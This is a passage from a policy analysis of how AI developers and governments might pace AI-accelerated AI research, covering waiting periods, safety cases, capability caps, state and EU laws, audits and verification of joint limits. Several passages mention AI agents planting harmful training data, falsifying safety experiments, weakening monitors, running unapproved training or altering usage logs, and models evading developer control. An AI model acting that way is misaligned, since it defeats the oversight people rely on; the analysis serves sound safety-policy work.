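Clymer and colleagues recommend what a developer should have ready before each of two thresholds. The first is when giving up AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half the technical staff. By then, they want people at the company to understand how it trains and tests its models, down to the details that safety depends on. Otherwise agents could plant harmful material in training data, falsify safety experiments or weaken the systems that monitor them.

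The company should also have tools that detect agents misusing large amounts of compute, for example by starting unapproved training runs. Both measures have to work against agents that try to get around them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

The second threshold concerns rapid improvement with few resources. AI agents cross it if they could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training and help from only a handful of people with general technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues think that agents may never cross this threshold, because rapid improvement with few resources may be impossible through software alone.

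Before it does happen, they want the company to be able to do two more things:

- It should rapidly tell its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally.
- It should be able to stop well-funded attackers, insiders and its own AI systems from copying its critical software.

Theft matters more at this stage because a stolen model could keep improving after the thief had it.

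Nobody knows exactly what a model two tiers away will be able to do, which is partly why Anthropic stopped listing controls for such models. But none of these four measures depends on which weapon or attack the model might help with. Strong security for the weights, for example, is useful whether the danger turns out to be biological or digital. The designers of a filter for dangerous requests, however, have to know what to filter. A developer can therefore build the general protections early and leave the specific ones until it knows more.

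Preparation also takes skilled people away from work that earns money. Anthropic appears to have accepted some of this loss. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it has moved dozens of technical staff into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others will follow, including people who lead its capabilities work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that much ordinary security work remained 18 months after Anthropic activated ASL-3.

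### Safeguards before internal use

A developer can require tests, access limits and monitoring before anyone in the company may use a new model for research. Safeguards that apply only at release do not cover this internal use. Amodei's proposed law would also let the government block internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

Anthropic's new waiting period is a modest version of this idea. The company says that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models' capabilities (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days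 at first, with an agency able to extend the period substantially.

Unlike a safeguard requirement, a fixed wait can run out before the tests are finished. An outside review as long as METR's 11-week study of Anthropic would fit into a 90-day wait, but not a 60-day or 14-day one. A stronger rule would set a minimum wait and keep the model out of capability research until the required safeguards were working.

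### What a 14-day wait costs

Staff can keep working with the previous model during the 14-day wait, so the time lost depends on how much better the new model is. If all research stopped, each generation would take 14 days longer. If the new model would have doubled the pace of research, the company loses seven days, because 14 days of work with the old model would have taken seven with the new one. If the new model would have made research only 25% faster, it loses about three days.

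The table gives these losses as a share of the normal time between models, on the assumption that the pace of research determines when the next model arrives.

| Time between models | All research stops | New model would double the pace | New model would add 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8% longer | 4% longer | 2% longer |
| 3 months | 15% longer | 8% longer | 3% longer |
| 1 month | 47% longer | 23% longer | 9% longer |

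If a company would have spent a week testing a new model before using it anyway, half of the wait costs it nothing.

Frequent releases do not by themselves make the rule cause long delays. Suppose a company's new models together make its research four times as fast over a year. The company would lose 14 days in total if two models each doubled the pace, and 18 days if twelve models each added about 12%. The wait noticeably slows research only if every month brings a large improvement, which is the situation it is meant for. Even then, if each monthly model doubled the pace of research, a generation would take 37 days instead of 30. A 60-day wait would stretch it to 60 days.

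More detailed models give similar results. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 14-day rule in force throughout the takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, he estimates delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The two analyses are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model.

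Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short, because if six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, the waits add up to at most 12 weeks. According to The Straits Times, Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Lifland also sees some value in practising the technique before it matters more. That seems fair, but a rule that adds a few weeks isn't enough when safeguards are a year from completion.

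Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. Those decisions are hard to check from outside, but complete logs of how staff use new models would help an embedded evaluator (an outside reviewer working inside the company) check them.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety-case rule stops training unless the developer can show that continuing is safe enough, whereas with ordinary tests, training usually continues unless somebody finds a problem. At an agreed point, such as a saved checkpoint or a particular perplexity score, the developer submits its argument and evidence. Reviewers look for flaws, and the run resumes only if they find the argument sound.

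Both companies now support something close to this. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. It would focus the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the model, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved.

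Pachocki had already called for shared standards for red-teaming safety cases, in which people attack the argument that a model is safe before the model is first used. He also wanted developers to commit to limits they would not cross until monitoring reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Amodei wants the law to block training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Diario TI, he wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds and proposes no values himself.

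A safety case for training has to cover a model that does not exist yet. Some arguments rest on containment, such as the model having no internet access during training. Others rest on the model being too weak to do harm, and these stop being valid once it improves beyond what the developer assumed, which happens sooner when progress is faster. A safety case should therefore state the range of capability it covers, and the developer should have to stop training and write a new one when the model leaves that range.

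Human reviewers may struggle to keep up. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. If AI does most of the research and people must check the safety case, development will probably go only as fast as people can check, which safety advocates may consider an advantage.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports required risk assessments but doubts they would constrain companies. He can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or Anthropic itself would find hard to game. Lifland thinks risk assessment currently can't avoid contested judgement calls. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts companies' judgement less than the government's, but he would rather pace progress by capping the compute that companies use for AI research. Counting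 chips is easier than judging risk arguments, but a cap measured in chips allows more progress as software becomes more efficient.

Competition is the other difficulty, and it helped persuade Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A shared rule would remove much of that objection, but competing companies would have to agree to it or governments would have to impose it.

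### Limiting each step

A developer can also limit progress itself by capping how much more capable each new model may be than the last, or how quickly new models arrive. Both caps are meant to allow time for tests and safeguards before the next step.

Anthropic's postponed training run slows progress once but doesn't set a continuing limit. Business Standard reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's October filing mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining by more than a month. If that was the same delay, Anthropic chose it before determining that the company had met its acceleration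 threshold, so the threshold didn't trigger the delay.

The delay probably does little to slow capabilities, because Anthropic did not stop its research. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The run may start with better methods than it would have had in November. The delay is more useful for security, since it gives staff six weeks to strengthen their defences before there is a new model to steal. That is a little over a tenth of the time a year-long security project needs. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, so the public has to take Anthropic's word for the delay.

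OpenAI's proposal is more ambitious and less specific. Altman and Brockman want to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's capabilities grow. They reason that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They consider perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for the thresholds.

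Perplexity is an awkward basis for tiers. It measures how well a model predicts text, not how far the model exceeds a person. Companies also use different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and no one knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Evenly spaced thresholds would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability, so the spacing would have to shrink.

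A capability limit, however, applies whatever caused the progress. OpenAI says that its models' perplexity improved much faster in 2026, mainly because of long-term research and investment in compute and only partly because of automation. OpenAI would have to work out how much of that acceleration came from AI under a rate threshold like Anthropic's, but would only have to measure the model under a capability limit.

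Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Limits on speed are no more developed. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has described how people could keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that even this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

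A company that limits itself may fall behind. OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so he wants to pause AI research soon and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

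### Rules that catch ordinary research

A rule that restricts the use of AI to improve AI has to specify which uses it covers. Dean Ball warns in Hyperdimensional that fear of self-improvement could lead to policies that treat this longstanding practice as a danger in itself. Developers also rely on AI to monitor other AI systems, improve security and study how models work. Ball thinks progress on safety would be much harder, perhaps impossible, without this help. Some of the same research also makes models more capable, so a rule can't cleanly separate safety work from capabilities work.

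Amodei accepts much of this. He notes that AI companies have used models for years to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. He wants to draw a line somewhere between such work and AI that builds its own successor without human involvement or understanding.

A waiting period restricts only the newest model, so it does not affect most ordinary research. An engineer could still use last quarter's model to write training code. Under Anthropic's rule, the new model could help build a safety monitor from its first day, but it could not filter data to improve its successor until the 14 days were over. A study of how the new model works would be harder to classify if it also revealed a cheaper way to train the next one. If the law required the wait, someone other than the company would have to decide such cases. According to Diario TI, Amodei would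 apply the law only to frontier companies, not to smaller developers.

Ball does support rules for the largest companies, including embedded evaluators, disclosure of worrying incidents, rigorous cybersecurity and audits. These rules would expose many problems but would not hold back a model with unfinished safeguards. A limit on capability seems to meet his objection better than a ban on particular methods, because developers could use AI however they liked until they reached the limit.

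### Three test cases

Suppose a developer's best model is 18 months of baseline progress below the next threshold and 6 months past the last one. The safeguards for the next tier take 12 months to build, and the developer starts on them today unless the option sets another date. The options face three situations:

- **Steady twofold progress:** the developer reaches the threshold in nine months.
- **Sudden jump:** progress has been normal, and the next model, due in six months, should add six months of progress. It adds 24 instead.
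- **False alarm:** test scores suggest that the pace has doubled, but it hasn't, so the threshold is still 18 months away.

| Option | Steady twofold progress | Sudden jump | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier chosen by forecast | The run that would cross the threshold waits three months for safeguards | Wrong tier, unless the forecast allowed for a jump | Stricter safeguards than a run needs |
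| Warning line 10 months of progress below the threshold | Comes five months before the threshold, so safeguards are seven months late | The model passes both lines in one run | Extra tests |
| Test after every four months of progress | A test every two months | Finds the crossing during the run, two months of progress late | Extra tests |
| Work on the next tier starts at the last threshold | Safeguards ready just in time | Safeguards ready just in time | Safeguards ready a year early |
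| Safeguards before internal use | The new model waits three months | The model waits six months, but a thief could still copy it | A short delay for extra tests |
| Safety case for training | Training stops for about three months | Training stops when the model leaves the range the case covers | Training may stop without good reason |
| At most eight months of progress per model, and 1.5 times the baseline rate | Safeguards ready just in time | Training stops 10 months of progress below the threshold | Normal progress slows by a quarter |

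Only early preparation has the safeguards ready in all three cases without holding back a model, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that the pace has changed. But it leaves no spare time in the first two cases. If the safeguards took 13 months, or if the twofold speed-up kept growing, they would be late. So the developer also needs a rule that stops the run or keeps the model out of use when the safeguards aren't finished.

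Such rules differ most in how they handle the sudden jump. A developer that tests only finished models discovers the jump after the training run, when the dangerous weights already exist. Tests during the run help if they can detect the new ability. A cap on each model's progress keeps the developer furthest from the threshold, but only if danger grows roughly in line with the score. OpenAI's experience with mathematics suggests that a major new ability could appear within a permitted step, so a developer that uses a cap still needs strong security during training. Stopping training won't help if the jump comes from a new way of using a finished model.

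If an alarm proves false, slowing down or stopping will have set a developer back more than testing or building safeguards early. This is a reason to require better evidence before slowing down or stopping, but better evidence takes time to gather. In the earlier example, a company needed about five months to confirm from its test scores that its pace had doubled. If the doubling was real, this developer would make 10 months of baseline progress while it waited, more than half the distance to the threshold. It would do better to start building the safeguards at the first sign of acceleration. If the alarm proved false, they would be ready six months early.

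## Law, audits and coordination between developers

A developer that starts building safeguards at the first sign of acceleration pays for them even if the acceleration turns out not to be real, while its competitors may build none. A law can require all of them to build safeguards. Its usefulness against the risks of self-improvement depends on whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, whether it mentions self-improvement or loss of control, how often it requires a new assessment, and who decides that a model has crossed a threshold.

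### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law in the United States on the safety of frontier AI. The law places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

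The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. It must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

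- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 therefore covers loss of control but doesn't mention self-improvement. A doubling in the pace of research is not an incident and may harm nobody directly. It matters under the law only if the company connects it to one of the three listed dangers.

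New York's RAISE Act has almost the same definitions. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states require developers to submit a summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer in California can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the state's emergency office in writing, while in New York a state office must agree to the change, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Neither law specifies how often developers must make these assessments.

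New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to follow the developer's own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. These developers all have annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

Illinois goes further and is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, and its first duties begin in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of the bill that passed its first chamber, repeats most of California's wording and requires an audit every year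 from 2028. The developer hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

All three laws define a frontier model by the same fixed amount of computing power. This threshold becomes less useful as software improves. If software efficiency triples in a year, a developer can match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a third of the compute. If software progress were twice as fast, the developer would need only a ninth, or about 10^25 operations, and the laws would not apply to the resulting model. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition each year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

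### Europe and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to Business Standard, companies must assess and reduce those risks, test their models against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains in more detail how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control, among other risks, and lists the abilities to self-improve and to automate AI research as possible sources of risk. The EU's AI Office supervises signatories, but they define their own risk tiers. They normally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The Code asks them to assess risk throughout a model's life, but the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market,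 so it is harder to say whether they cover a model that never leaves the company.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method.

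| Rule | Covers internal use? | Mentions self-improvement or loss of control? | How often? | Who decides that a threshold is crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Partly | Both, in the Code | Reports on top models at least every six months, with exceptions | The company, under the AI Office's supervision |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Loss of control | Framework review every year, internal-use summaries every three months by default | The company |
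| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Loss of control | As in California, but the state must agree to a different schedule | The company |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | Loss of control | As in New York, plus an annual audit from 2028 | The company, while an auditor checks compliance |
| White House accord | Training, but not internal use by name | Neither by name, though it covers alignment and unintended hacking | No set interval | The company |

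Every entry in the last column has the same weakness, which is that developers define their own thresholds. The state laws allow this partly because legislators built on frameworks that the companies had already written. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, object by comparing AI developers to food and drug makers, who cannot be the only judges of whether their products are safe. They want governments, universities and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check them. Their argument is especially strong for a rate threshold, because a company has so much discretion over the baseline.

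### Anthropic's determination under these rules

The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect when Anthropic decided on 10 November 2026 that it had met its acceleration threshold. SB 53 was in effect, but it probably did not require Anthropic to announce the decision, because the decision was not a safety incident and Anthropic based it on future models.

If the company included the acceleration in an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, California should have received a summary. But those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public instead learned of the decision from a filing meant for investors.

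SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so it could bind a company whose framework promises stronger security at a certain speed-up. However, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. A promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy is therefore not automatically enforceable. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

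### What an annual audit can miss

An annual audit covers 12 months of progress at the baseline rate. If progress is twice as fast, the audit covers two years of baseline progress, and if it is five times as fast, five years. The table gives the equivalent figures for shorter audit intervals, in months of baseline progress, rounded. In the last column, progress starts at twice the baseline rate, and the speed-up doubles over the following year.

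| Time between checks | Baseline rate | Twice the rate | Five times the rate | Compounding from twice the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 15 | 7 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 30 | 14 |
| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 60 | 35 |

If thresholds are 24 months apart at the baseline rate, a developer moving twice as fast could cross one between one annual audit and the next. At five times the rate, it could cross two or three.

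More frequent audits would help only as long as each one could finish before the next was due. If each audit should cover no more than a year of progress at the baseline rate, a developer moving five times as fast would need one about every ten weeks. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, so an investigation of that length would still be under way when the next was due.

Audits in Illinois also start late. If an auditor began on 1 January 2028 and worked for 11 weeks, and the developer took the full 30 days allowed to publish the findings, the report would appear in mid-April 2028, about 17 months after Anthropic's determination. At twice the baseline rate, Anthropic would have made nearly three years' worth of baseline progress in those 17 months.

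A bigger problem is that the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law, including whether it followed its own framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. A company that sets its acceleration threshold at five times the baseline rate of progress could reach four times the baseline and still pass.

The audit can still be useful because auditors get access to unredacted material and must examine the company's internal controls. They could find that staff skipped promised tests or that nobody had the authority to stop a training run. Such faults may last for years, so an annual check can catch them even when models change every month. To follow the models themselves, the state would need the quarterly summaries, which would have to include measurements of the pace of research.

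State officials may not see the full audit report either. Under the engrossed bill, the developer may redact it for trade secrets, security and several other reasons, even in the copy it gives officials on request. METR's study of Anthropic showed that redactions can remove most of the useful evidence.

### Federal policy

The US government has preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers for about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Access at that stage is still too late to affect how the developer uses the model internally.

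Outsiders had trouble judging even this arrangement, because the government kept the details confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models.

Proposals for federal legislation include a House member's discussion draft (the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act*) and a White House proposal that AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed in July as not yet enacted. After Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on 30 November, Business Standard reviewed existing rules. It named the EU's law and those of California and New York, but no federal statute, and observed that none limits how quickly models can improve themselves.

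### Why slowing down alone is costly

Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each needs another six months to finish its safeguards. If both wait, neither falls behind, but if only one waits, it loses six months to its competitor and the public still faces a model without proper safeguards. When progress runs at twice the baseline rate, those six months equal a year at the baseline rate. Each developer may therefore keep going even if both would prefer that everyone waited.

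Safeguards can also use extra compute, even when they cause no delay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If monitoring takes 20% more compute for the same work, a competitor with the same chips and no monitoring can do 1.2 times as much.

Coordination is easier if companies want to slow down together. Each then mainly needs assurance that the others will slow down too, which good monitoring can provide. If a company would rather race even when everyone else slows down, monitoring isn't enough, and someone has to penalize racing.

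### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop training or deploying models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptable. In explaining why it dropped this commitment, Anthropic said the old policy was meant to solve the collective-action problem. When a model reached an important threshold, the company would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act.

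Anthropic gave three reasons why this had not worked. Its unclear test results weakened its public case, governments had moved slowly as US policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards alone.

The old commitment was also less firm than many people believed. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause back to the 2023 policy, where it applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government to regulate.

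Under its earlier policy, Anthropic began with a high standard and could lower it if competitors had weaker ones. Under the new policy, it promises a more modest standard whatever competitors do, and will go further if they do or if it has a clear lead. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar.

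Anthropic also promises that if it goes ahead partly on the grounds that a model adds little to the risk competitors already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report containing that argument.

Williams and Freund worry that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would also have been a believable warning, because it would have hurt the company. A company that reports that the risk is too high but continues anyway is much less likely to make others act. Williams and Freund add that other companies may copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

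Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it had kept the promise and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot.

That seems a good reason to drop a promise the company wouldn't keep, but not to drop it without a replacement. Williams and Freund made the same point in March, arguing that if only collective action can keep the risk low, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since done so. Business Standard reports that in June, before his autumn essays on pacing, he called for mandatory testing, outside assessments and government powers to restrict dangerous deployments. A company can ask for a law and still lobby over the details, so the strength of this answer depends on which bills Anthropic supports.

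### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows weaker safeguards because of what a competitor does. The clause applies if another developer releases, or even just develops, a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements for that type of capability on three conditions:

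- It finds that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is clearest for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a particular weapon from a competitor's unprotected model, OpenAI's filter may prevent very few attacks. The third condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but it only keeps OpenAI's safeguards slightly stronger than those of the least careful company. If that company weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI could weaken its own too.

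The clause makes less sense for self-improvement, one of the framework's three tracked categories. An attacker needs only one model to help with a weapon, so a second may add little danger. But two companies that fully automate their research each run a separate risk of losing control, and competition between them could increase both risks. OpenAI should therefore find it hard to meet the first condition for self-improvement.

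It may also find it hard to confirm what a competitor is doing, because the most important use of such a model would be internal. This uncertainty makes the clause hard to invoke, but it could also lead a company to feel pressure from a competitor whose progress it can only guess at. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

### Proposals for joint limits

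Amodei's September essay set out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek report on OpenAI's proposals, Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei, but the companies had not yet agreed on basic standards for independent evaluation.

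An embedded evaluator could reduce the delays in an annual audit, because they can see training plans, internal test scores and logs as they appear and don't have to spend weeks learning how the company works. The evaluator also needs the right to report findings to someone outside the company. If the company can remove whatever it likes from the published findings, competitors and governments have little to rely on. Reporting directly to a regulator could protect trade secrets while still letting someone outside the company see the evidence.

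OpenAI proposed international technical standards later in September. InfoCom reports that these would include shared measurements of progress towards recursive self-improvement, rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review, and common procedures for reporting incidents. Existing government AI safety institutes would help develop them. OpenAI said it did not intend the standards as a system for licensing models or approving them before release, and each government would decide whether to put the standards into law.

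Shared measurements would be valuable because each company now chooses its own baseline. But companies could still gain an advantage by ignoring a voluntary standard. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as opposing fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". Governments would have to adopt a rule for that position to bind anyone else.

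Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, favours continuing development, with a coordinated slowdown when companies need time to build confidence in their safety measures. He thinks voluntary frameworks like those of OpenAI and Anthropic could eventually become mandatory standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies might oversee.

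Cooperation between governments has barely begun. According to Axios, the United States and China agreed in September to a dialogue on advanced AI and announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could help in an emergency, but it doesn't limit research or let either country check how fast the other is progressing.

### What a joint limit would have to verify

Companies will accept a limit more readily if they can tell whether their competitors are keeping to it. They would need to verify at least three things.

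**Research compute.** Outsiders can count a data centre's chips and estimate its power use, but they will find it harder to see what the chips are doing. Suppose a company is allowed to use 40% of its chips for research and the rest to serve customers. If it secretly moves another 10% of all its chips to research, its research compute rises by a quarter, but the building and the power bill may look the same. To verify compliance, inspectors would need trustworthy records of how the company divides its chips between the two uses.

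Checking compliance with a rule on internal model use, such as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, requires knowing when training ended, who used the model afterwards and what they used it for. Complete logs could provide most of this information, but an AI agent with enough access might alter them. An evaluator would need copies that neither the research staff nor the models can change.

The rate of progress is the hardest to verify. METR's plausible range for Anthropic is about 1.3 to 3 times its old pace, so if companies agreed to stay below 1.5 times the baseline rate, that range would include both compliance and a serious breach. A company could also withhold its best model from evaluators. Compute records would help detect this, because a large training run with no corresponding model should prompt questions.

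A limit on compute or on internal use is therefore easier to enforce than a limit on the rate. The companies could use estimates of the rate to decide when to tighten those limits, much as a central bank watches inflation but sets interest rates.

Audits and coordination are harder between countries. An American company might accept METR staff in its offices, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors read the logs of its best models. An early agreement would probably have to rely on things both sides can observe from further away, such as chips and data centres.

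### The case against slowing down

The US government's main objection is that a slowdown would put America's lead at risk. Trump said in May that he refused to sign the first version of the June order because the country was ahead of China and everyone else, and he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The order he later signed makes it US policy to promote AI innovation and security by working with private companies, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

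The strength of this objection depends on the size of the lead and on whether competitors are accelerating too. A developer moving at twice the baseline rate could spend half its time waiting for safeguards without losing any of its lead over a competitor moving at the baseline rate. If the competitor has also doubled its pace, every month of waiting reduces the lead by a month. A government that opposes any delay because of China should therefore want good measurements of how fast both Chinese developers and its own are moving.

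Slowing down would also delay benefits, including some for safety. OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper, speed up work on alignment and improve the defence of critical infrastructure. Exempting safety research would keep some of these benefits, though it is hard to separate from other AI research.

Others distrust the companies' motives. Business Today has covered accusations that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are slowing AI progress, and asked in its headline whether the aim is safety or market control. An agreement between the leading companies could protect their position, especially if they wrote the technical rules themselves. That is a good reason for a public body to set the limits and for the limits to bind the leading companies first, but it isn't evidence that the risk is false.

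The objections are much weaker against audits and reporting, which take little time away from research. The Trump administration partly accepts this. The accord says each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, but it also calls for outside auditors and says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.
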